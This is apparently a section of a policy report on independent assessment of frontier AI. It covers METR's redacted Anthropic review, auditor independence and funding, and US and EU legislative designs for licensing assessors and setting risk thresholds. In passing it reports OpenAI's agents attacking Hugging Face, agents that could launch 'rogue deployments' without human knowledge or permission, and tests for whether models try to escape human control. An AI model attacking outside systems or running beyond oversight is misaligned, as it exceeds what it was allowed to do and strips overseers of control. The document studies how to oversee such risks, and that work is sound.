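Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) before publication, and METR discloses that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR kept control of its conclusions and the right to disclose whether they depended on redacted material, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

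The redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as METR acknowledges, though they don't make its conclusion wrong. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and the team was not unanimous. Another competent group might have chosen 1.4 from the same records, which would have put Anthropic much further from its threshold.

Some redactions affect important questions, such as whether progress will accelerate further. According to Mowshowitz, METR found no bottleneck that would prevent this, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the redacted evidence is stronger than the published case. That may be right, but readers cannot check it.

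Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Other companies can then copy good practices, and outside scientists can form their own views. Publication also lets people judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. Cotra thinks METR came fairly close to this ideal when it investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, although it did not share its prompts or code. The Anthropic assessment fell well short.

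Giving evaluators more access can lead to more redaction. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) but removed nothing from it. However, the three reviewers had seen only the company's internal version of the risk report. A review without redactions can simply mean that the evaluator saw little that the company would want to hide.

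Hidden evidence would be a bigger problem if a legal penalty depended on it. A company would want to challenge the evidence in court, and its rivals would want to know whether officials had treated all companies alike. A second evaluator or a regulator could read the full version in confidence, which would test METR's judgement without helping competitors. Anthropic could also release the evidence after a year, when most of it would be less useful to rivals. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena the company.

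### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord is voluntary and contains four commitments:

1. An internal team monitors the safety of the company's models.
2. The company establishes technical safety controls.
3. Outside auditors or evaluators assess whether the controls work.
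4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the findings and the response.

In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The third commitment brings in outsiders, but each company chooses them.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the accord's deadlines, which the companies agreed with the administration's AI task force. By December 31 the companies must form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for the controls. By January 31, 2027, they must have minimum internal standards for the controls and should aim to hold the first board review. An auditor hired in December could therefore wait a month for standards to audit against, which each company will write for itself. The companies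 did not agree on a deadline for the auditors to finish.

Desai (2026) points out in the Fortune article *Schellman CEO* that the accord also doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could hire assessors of very different quality and both keep their promise. One might hire the firm that designed its controls, or agree to a scope so narrow that the assessor never looks at the main risks.

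Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments, so stricter rules about who qualifies could bring it business. The gap in the accord is real whatever Desai's motives, but there is more reason to be cautious about the proposed remedies, which include accreditation "where appropriate". If accreditation rewarded experience with ordinary corporate audits, it could favour firms like Schellman over research groups that know more about AI models.

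Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls for evaluators who have expertise in testing frontier models, hold no equity in the company, and don't depend on it financially or operationally. These conditions are sensible, but Anthropic decides whether an evaluator meets them. For example, a consulting firm that earns some of its income by helping customers adopt Claude might or might not count as financially dependent. These details will matter more if the accord becomes law, which the White House is considering, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

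### Paying the assessor

An assessor that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to please the developer. Suppose an audit firm earns $2 million a year from a developer, and a harsh report would raise the chance of losing the contract by 30 percentage points. The report would cost the firm $600,000 in expected fees for the following year, even if the developer never mentioned the contract.

METR avoids this by relying mainly on donations. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. It does use many free tokens, which an evaluator with a small budget would struggle to replace. Some of its money comes from the UK AI Security Institute and a contract with the European AI Office, so it is more clearly independent of developers than of governments. Donations also may not be enough to fund regular audits of every frontier company.

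The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal clearinghouse to separate the payment from the choice of auditor. It would:

- oversee AI auditing firms
- accredit those that meet minimum standards
- use fees from companies that opt in to support auditors, including new ones
- assign an auditor to each audit

In the earlier example, a developer that could shop around among three testers had a 66% chance of getting a dangerous model cleared. If the clearinghouse assigned one tester, the chance would fall to 30%. In US financial audits, an independent board oversees the auditors, but companies still choose and pay them.

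Some evidence from pollution auditing suggests that such a system can work. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues studied audits in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. They randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid the auditors from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much random assignment contributed. Rechecking a pollution reading is also much easier than rechecking a judgement about an AI model.

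The clearinghouse's weak point is that participation is voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad result can stay out. Congress would probably have to make participation compulsory for frontier developers. An administration that controlled the clearinghouse might also bring back political influence by refusing to accredit an auditor it disliked. Random assignment would at least stop officials from choosing a hostile auditor for a particular company.

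### Access that a company can withdraw

METR depends on companies for access even though it doesn't take their money. Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and gave it private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concludes that the companies' agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" but could not have made them very hard to stop. In a rogue deployment, agents run without human knowledge or permission.

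The companies could not block the report, but each could leave the exercise silently before approving the use of its private information, so a reader can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left because of an embarrassing result. METR also admits that its need for good relations affected its decisions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. A regulator would need such comparisons to apply one threshold to everyone.

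METR does criticise its hosts, however. In May, METR (2026) published a review finding that an Anthropic report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small, poorly framed staff survey. Anthropic gave METR much deeper access later that year. Another company might have stopped cooperating, and METR could not have prevented it. A legal right of access, like the one Illinois gives auditors, would remove that threat. Without legislation, evaluators could announce at the start which companies are taking part, so that everyone would notice if one withdrew.

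Deep access also creates security risks. METR (2026) reports two incidents. In March, attackers stole one of its access keys for public models. In May, they probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. An evaluator that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target, so accreditation should probably cover its security as well as its testing skills.

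### Too few assessors, with similar concerns

The Anthropic assessment took about 28 person-weeks of METR's time. Repeating it every three months at all six companies in the accord would occupy about 13 people full-time and cover only one kind of risk. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face, but other developers will be looking for assessors at the same time.

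Combining different kinds of expertise would help. Desai points out that technical evaluators understand how models behave, while professional auditors know how to examine controls and evidence. The American accountancy body AICPA and the certifier AIUC now offer a package that combines a standard audit of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. The clearinghouse's funding for new auditors should also increase their number over time. But if accreditation is strict from the first day, the shortage could worsen at first, and small developers may not be able to afford an audit.

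Some critics also suspect evaluators of sharing an ideology. METR was founded out of concern that humanity could lose control of AI. Its funders include some with links to effective altruism, a movement that has long warned about AI catastrophes, as well as more conventional foundations such as Pew and Packard. But Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected the substantial acceleration it found at Anthropic, and that METR's Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. This is some evidence against bias, though a skeptic could object that the larger speed-up was also the more alarming result.

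A shared outlook is more likely to affect which risks evaluators study. METR focuses on loss of control, so nobody should expect it to measure discrimination or bad medical advice. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could neglect the harms that affect people most, overlook the most important ways risks arise, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites as an example a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. A published list of the risks an assessment must cover would reduce all three dangers, and evaluators with different backgrounds could divide the list between them.

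### No mandate to decide acceptable risk

Nobody elected METR, Schellman or ISO, so they don't have the authority to decide how much danger the public should accept, but independent bodies like these can still design or run tests.

Estimating a risk and judging whether it is acceptable can be hard to separate in practice. When METR agrees that a catastrophic risk is "low", it is estimating the risk, but readers may think METR means the risk is low enough to accept. Evaluators can reduce this confusion by giving a probability or a range, along with their reasons. If they can't quantify it, they can describe what they observed without rating the risk.

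Cotra thinks there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and that companies' safety claims are mostly too vague for anyone to verify. Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to focus on producing evidence before they start certifying compliance. Certifying a model as "safe" involves deciding how much risk is acceptable. Investigators who instead report that the model completed a network attack in six of ten attempts leave that decision to someone with the authority to make it.

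## How could the work be divided between them?

Public agencies can demand access and are accountable to voters, while independent bodies often find it easier to hire specialists and change their methods. Most detailed proposals therefore split the work between them. Financial regulators have shared the job of measuring risk with private organisations for decades, and the results have been mixed.

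### Three precedents from finance

A bank has to fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, called capital, to absorb losses. Riskier loans require more capital. The Basel II rules of 2004 let large banks estimate the risk of their loans with their own models, if their supervisors approved. In 2013 the Basel Committee, which writes these international rules, asked banks to rate the same hypothetical loans. Their answers differed so much that an outlying bank with a true capital ratio of 10% might have reported one as low as 8% or as high as 12%.

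In 2017 the committee added a floor. A bank's own model can't reduce its risk-weighted assets, the total that determines its capital requirement, below 72.5% of the figure from a standard formula. Suppose the formula gives €100 billion and the bank's model gives €50 billion. With an 8% requirement, the floor raises the bank's minimum capital from €4 billion to €5.8 billion.

If AI assessors choose their own methods, a regulator could likewise have them all assess the same models to see how far their answers differ, and use a common test to limit how lenient any of them can be. But bank supervisors already had a standard formula and years of loan defaults to check it against, and nobody has either for catastrophic harm from AI.

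Credit ratings show how a legal requirement can protect poor assessors. Companies that issue bonds choose and pay the agencies that rate them. From 1975, US federal rules relied on the ratings, for instance to decide how much capital a securities firm needed. Investors therefore needed ratings to comply, even if they doubted them. The official inquiry into the financial crisis found that in 2006 Moody's gave its top rating to 30 mortgage-related securities every working day, and that 83% of the mortgage securities given that rating that year were later downgraded. In 2010 Congress told regulators to remove ratings from their rules.

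A law that forces developers to hire an assessor would also guarantee assessors an income, so the government itself would have to check the assessors' quality. The comparison with credit rating agencies has limits, because the agencies did much better with ordinary corporate bonds, for which issuers also paid. They had far less experience with the new mortgage products, and AI assessors have similarly little experience.

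US accounting is a more encouraging example. A private body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, has written the standards since 1973. The Securities and Exchange Commission recognises them as authoritative for listed companies and can overrule the board. The board used to rely partly on voluntary contributions. Since 2002 listed companies have had to fund it through an annual fee, so they can't withhold money because they dislike a new standard.

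A mandatory fee protects a board from pressure by its funders but not by politicians. In 1994 the US Senate voted 88 to 9 against a plan by the Financial Accounting Standards Board to make companies count stock options as an expense. The board backed down and did not require it until 2004. Accounting standards define how to measure profit, and investors decide whether a company makes enough of it. A similar board for AI could define how to test a model's hacking skills, but someone else would still have to decide what level of skill is too high.

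### Regulatory markets

In 2023 Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a larger role for private bodies, which they call "regulatory markets". It would work like this:

1. The government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. Private regulators apply for a licence by showing that their methods can achieve it.
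3. Each AI company must buy regulation from a licensed regulator, but can choose which one.
4. The government monitors the results and can withdraw a regulator's licence.

Private regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods. One might inspect a company's code, while another might monitor its systems automatically. Competition might also make testing less dependent on any one institution. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues worry in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that a government institute could become a "single point of failure" if it lost its funding.

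The proposal depends on whether the government can observe the outcome, which it can for car crashes. If the limit is one injury crash per million miles, a private regulator whose clients have 100 such crashes in 50 million miles has clearly failed. Catastrophes are too rare to judge a regulator this way. Suppose the government will accept a 0.01% annual chance of a catastrophe, but one regulator's clients together pose a 1% chance. That regulator is 100 times over the limit, yet its clients have a 95% chance of going five years without a catastrophe.

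The government would have to judge private regulators by their methods instead, which would require much of the technical knowledge it had hoped to get from them. It could also count smaller incidents, such as AI agents breaking into outside systems, although these may be a poor guide to the chance of a catastrophe. Regulatory markets are therefore better suited to frequent harms, such as wrong medical advice, than to biological weapons.

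### How the draft Great American AI Act would license assessors

The closest American version is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would create independent verification organisations (IVOs), private assessors licensed by CAISI's director.

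An IVO applying for a licence would propose its own benchmarks, metrics and methods, and explain how it would keep them up to date. To grant the licence, the director would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate. Panels of experts could advise on particular dangers. Within a year of the law's enactment, each developer with a model trained using more than 10^26 operations and more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire an IVO, which would then report every six months.

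The auditors in Illinois mainly check whether a company has kept its own promises, while these assessors would also judge whether those promises are good enough. An IVO would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records. If it later learned something that invalidated a favourable finding, it would have seven days to tell the director.

Each IVO would choose its own measures, so two could reach opposite conclusions about the same model if, for example, one relied on laboratory questions and the other on a trial with novices. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to measure. Competition among IVOs may produce better evaluations, but developers would choose their IVOs and could prefer those with easy tests.

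The draft includes some protection against this. The director could order extra assessments to reproduce an IVO's findings, which would allow a comparison like the one the Basel Committee made between banks. The director would also have to revoke an IVO's licence if its methods became obsolete or if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. The commerce secretary would be allowed, but not required, to issue rules on "thresholds, methodologies, and other considerations" for managing catastrophic risk, and these could provide a common minimum.

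The draft may not make developers act on an IVO's recommendations. A developer could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an IVO, denying it access or not filing a required report, but the listed penalties for IVO assessments do not cover ignoring its recommendations. The developer would have to describe the actions, "if any", it had taken in response. It could therefore keep selling a model that an IVO had judged too dangerous, unless the director's rules made corrective action mandatory.

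IVOs would also face little legal risk. If a catastrophe occurred, nobody could sue a licensed IVO over its assessment except for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Immunity is understandable, because a single lawsuit over a catastrophe could bankrupt a small assessor, and few firms might enter the market without it. But with so little liability, an IVO's main reason to be careful would be the fear of losing its licence. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that public institutes could temporarily take on assessors' liability, which would also help new firms but leave victims with someone to sue.

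### Three years to build a profession

The draft's rules on frameworks and IVOs would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. The same limit would apply to the secretary's power to make rules, CAISI's new legal basis, and the ban on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models.

The expiry date leaves very little time for the assessments, although it does force Congress to review rules about a fast-changing technology. The Commerce Department could take 60 days to establish CAISI under the new law and another three months to appoint its director. That leaves about seven months to write the licensing rules with public comment, examine the applicants and let developers hire the successful ones. The assessments would begin around the end of the first year and stop two years later, after four or five rounds. A firm might hesitate to recruit biologists and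 build secure facilities for a market that could disappear so soon.

Three years is also too short to judge IVOs by results. In the example of the regulator whose clients pose a 1% annual risk, there is a 97% chance of no catastrophe in that time. Congress would have to base its decision on the quality of the assessments and any smaller incidents.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group criticized the plan for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The sponsors later moved the frontier rules into a separate bill and changed several of them.

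### What the sponsors changed in July

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues from both parties introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23. Under the bill, a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, rather than CAISI's director, would license the IVOs.

| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who must hire an IVO | Developers with over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years |
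| Smaller large developers | No separate audit | Yearly audit of compliance with their own frameworks |
| If a developer ignores an IVO's advice | The IVO could lose its licence | The IVO can keep its licence by showing that it found the problem and recommended an adequate remedy |
| Power to stop a dangerous model | No specific power | The commerce secretary can suspend or restrict it in an emergency |
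| Expiry | After three years | None in the sponsors' summary |

The new defence for IVOs fixes a flaw in the June draft, which could have punished a strict assessor for its client's behaviour. The emergency power fills a larger gap. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, an IVO would have to alert the secretary to an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours. A provisional order could last 45 days and a final one 90 days, with a right to a hearing and an appeal to the courts. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report each year on whether IVOs remained independent of the industry.

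Other changes narrow the law. In the June draft, many separate thefts by an unsupervised model could count as a catastrophe if they totaled more than $1 billion, but the July bill requires a single incident. The under secretary could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. The under secretary must consider better algorithms, although these are a reason to lower the compute threshold. As under SB 53, a developer that kept every training run below 10^26 operations would be exempt, however much it spent.

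The bill has made little progress. House leaders referred it to two committees on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). In late August, one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to consider and amend it in September. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, he also hoped to add rules on containing models, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues' *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) found that efforts to pass binding safeguards stalled in Congress in September.

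### Can an IVO measure whether benefits outweigh risk?

Both bills use the same standard. Safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. In symbols:

Σ (probability of benefit × size of benefit) > Σ (probability of catastrophe × size of harm)

Suppose a model brings $50 billion of benefits a year but could help someone cause a pandemic that kills a million people. If an assessor values each life at $10 million, the pandemic would cost $10 trillion, and the model passes a cost-benefit test as long as the annual chance of the pandemic is below one in 200. Koessler and colleagues found that other industries accept at most a one-in-a-million annual chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people. The model could therefore pass even if the pandemic were nearly 5,000 times as likely as such an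 accident and killed 1,000 times as many people.

Even assessors who share these values could disagree about the result. If one puts the annual chance of a pandemic at one in 1,000, the expected harm is $10 billion and the model passes. If another puts it at one in 100, the expected harm is $100 billion and the model fails. A regulator has no existing test to determine which is right. Estimates from Murray and colleagues' human and simulated experts could differ more than tenfold for cyber crime, for which there is far more evidence.

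The benefits are also hard to estimate. A company's revenue leaves out the value of free services and includes sales taken from competitors. An assessor has to decide whether to count all of a model's benefits or only those the previous model didn't provide. If last year's model already provides $48 billion of the $50 billion, counting only the additional $2 billion lowers the highest acceptable chance of a pandemic from one in 200 to one in 5,000.

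The comparison also favours release in other ways. It counts all expected benefits but only catastrophic harms. A medical chatbot would get credit for every patient it helped, but fatal bad advice would not count against it. The bills also treat each model separately. If ten models each posed an independent 0.4% annual risk of catastrophe, all ten could pass, but the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year would be 3.9%.

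An IVO can therefore measure only some of the inputs to a judgement about whether a model meets this standard, such as how often the model completes an attack, how long its safeguards hold and how often false identities pass the company's vetting. The rest depends on forecasts and value judgements. If the law left these to each IVO, private firms would decide how much danger the public should accept. Congress or the Commerce Department could make much of that decision instead by specifying which benefits count, how to value a death, and the highest probability of mass death that any benefit could justify.

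### Public metrics without enforcement

The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3952), a U.S. Senate bill, would have the government work on the metrics themselves. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced it in February with Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, and two other senators. Like the June draft, it would give CAISI a statutory basis. CAISI would catalogue the metrics that companies and academics use, test how well they work, and develop or coordinate new ones.

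Testing the metrics is particularly useful because many academic benchmarks come without evidence that they are valid, as Bean and colleagues found, and developers have little commercial reason to check one another's tests. A consortium of companies, academics, federal laboratories and civil society groups would advise CAISI at least every three months. CAISI would also support voluntary standards that participants write by consensus.

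NIST and the Energy Department would run a seven-year programme of testbeds, which are facilities for repeatable experiments. They could use classified testbeds to study hacking and biological threats. Where practical, they would develop versions of tests that need small, medium and large amounts of computation. They would also study how much computation a test requires, which would help because a model's score depends on its token budget. Seven years is long enough to replace saturated tests several times.

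But no company would have to submit a model, and the bill gives CAISI no new enforcement powers. A company could also decide which of its information was confidential. CAISI could then share that information only in an aggregated form that didn't identify the company, so the public might learn that two of six models had failed a test but not which two.

S. 3952 therefore improves the measurement tools and leaves others to use them. Companies may cooperate more readily with an agency that can't punish them, and its scientists can admit that a test is flawed without undermining a penalty. The June draft gives CAISI almost the same tasks, so Congress could easily combine public work on metrics with licensed assessors.

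### Private standards under an EU mandate

The EU has a long-established system in which private bodies write technical rules that have legal effect. The European Commission asks European standards organisations, mainly CEN and CENELEC, to draft a "harmonised standard" for a law. Committees of experts, many of them from industry, write it. If the Commission accepts the standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard is then legally presumed to comply with the part of the law it covers.

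This works well for products such as toys. Legislators require that toys don't choke small children, and engineers specify the size of the parts. A company can use another method if it shows that its toys are as safe as the law requires.

Setting standards for AI has been harder. In May 2023 the Commission requested ten standards for high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applications, with a deadline of April 2025. The standards organisations missed it, and in late 2025 they introduced special measures to speed up the work. The missing standards were one reason the EU postponed its main rules on high-risk systems. The AI Act also allows harmonised standards for general-purpose models, and the Code of Practice serves in their place until they exist.

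Even the original timetable would be a problem for frontier models, because their time horizons would grow 64-fold in two years at the recent rate. A standard that named a particular hacking benchmark would probably be obsolete on publication. A standard would last longer if it specified how to run any such test, including how to choose a token budget, how many attempts to make and what evidence of validity to provide.

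Engineers on a standards committee have no better claim than METR to decide what risk to the public is acceptable. The Commission can limit their influence by making its request specific, rejecting a weak draft, or writing "common specifications" itself if the standards organisations fail. These organisations also earn money by selling their documents, which has limited public access. In 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that people must have access to certain toy standards because harmonised standards form part of EU law.

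### Who should write which test?

All these designs leave open which organisation should create a particular test. Thurnherr and colleagues compare four options:

- a government institute does the work itself
- the institute works with outside experts under contract
- a third party works independently with a grant
- the AI company builds the test

Their abstract refers to nine criteria for choosing among these, but the paper describes eight, four about the risk and four about the testing method. The table applies the criteria to two examples, a classified test of whether a model can solve the problem that stopped a past biological weapons programme and a public benchmark of everyday hazards, similar to AILuminate.

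| Criterion | Classified biology test | Public hazard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | Very rare, mostly in government laboratories | Widely available |
| Sensitive information | Secret weapons research | Little, apart from the hidden prompts |
| Urgency | High if models are close to the ability | Moderate, since usable benchmarks exist |
| Incentives to prevent the harm | Outsiders would suffer most of a huge loss, so independence matters greatly | Customers notice some failures, so companies have more reason to prevent them |
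| Access to the model | Deep, including versions without safeguards | The ordinary public interface |
| Cost | High, with secure facilities and expert time | Moderate, and members of a consortium can share it |
| Skill in testing methods | High, to bring out the model's full ability | Moderate, mainly writing prompts and checking graders |
| Ease of checking the test | Low, because few people may see it | High, if the scoring rules are public |

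Thurnherr and colleagues apply the criteria in two steps. They first ask which organisations can develop the test. Among those, they look for one that can do it quickly and has no serious conflict of interest. If the best candidate does have a conflict, they ask whether a public body could tell if the test didn't work.

Secrecy excludes most private organisations from writing the classified test, so a government institute should write it, with help from contractors who have security clearance. Thurnherr and colleagues reach the same conclusion for a similar test of advanced biological weapons. The main weakness is that few outsiders could find a mistake in the test, so a second group with clearance should check it, as the Federation of American Scientists proposed for the classified cyber process under Executive Order 14409.

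Many organisations could write the public benchmark, so independence and ease of checking matter more than ability when choosing one. A non-profit with a public grant or a consortium in which AI companies are a minority would be a good choice. The government could check a sample of the prompts and grades, but it has little reason to use its few weapons experts' time on questions about bad financial advice.

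Governments don't always need to run the tests for biological risks themselves. Thurnherr and colleagues warn against overestimating the need for security clearances, because much of the information that would help a novice is already public. To test whether a model helps people use such information, they recommend funding several third parties and possibly requiring AI companies to develop tests that others can check. Hong and colleagues ran a trial of this kind with 153 novices, which required skilled biologists and a laboratory but no classified information.

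The criteria can conflict, and they aren't weighted. If a new danger appears, the developer might be able to build a test in a month and a government institute in six. Urgency then favours the developer, even though the institute is more independent. One answer is to use the developer's test for the first few months and have the institute check it against a small set of secret tasks. The criteria also cover only the design of a test, not what score should count as dangerous.

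### The designs compared

| Design | Choose the measure | Set the acceptable level | Run the tests | Enforce the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory markets | Licensed private regulators | Government | Private regulators | Private regulators; the government supervises them |
| June draft | Each IVO, with CAISI's approval | Congress in general terms, then each IVO; Commerce can add thresholds | Developers and IVOs | US and state attorneys general; CAISI can revoke an IVO's licence |
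| July bill | Each IVO, with the under secretary's approval | The same general standard; Commerce sets minimum requirements for frameworks | Developers and IVOs | As in June, plus emergency orders from the commerce secretary |
| S. 3952 | CAISI and voluntary standards groups | Nobody | NIST and Energy Department testbeds, for volunteers | Nobody |
| EU harmonised standards | Standards committees, at the Commission's request | Legislators in general terms, with details from the committees | Developers or outside assessors, depending on the product | Public authorities |

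The designs differ most in how they choose measures. Regulatory markets and the two House bills rely on competition between assessors, S. 3952 relies on public research, and the EU relies on consensus. Competition is probably the quickest way to find new methods, but it makes results hard to compare. Consensus produces one shared method, but often too late. Public research can provide common tests before everyone agrees on a standard, but only if Congress keeps funding it and companies supply their models.

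All five are weakest on setting the acceptable level of risk. Hadfield and Clark clearly give the task to government, but their proposal works best where officials can count the harm. The House bills contain a standard that sounds like a limit but could permit very large risks. In the EU, legislators left some value judgements vague, so committees may end up making them.

A law could combine licensed assessors with a few common public tests, much as bank regulators combined banks' own models with a floor. Each IVO would use its own methods, but every model would also have to pass the public tests. As in the earlier example of three testers, requiring a model to pass more than one assessment would let fewer dangerous models through but cause more false alarms. If an IVO and the public tests each wrongly flag 10% of harmless models, and their errors are independent, 19% of harmless models would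 fail at least one. Regulators should therefore probably examine a model more closely before banning it for a single failure.
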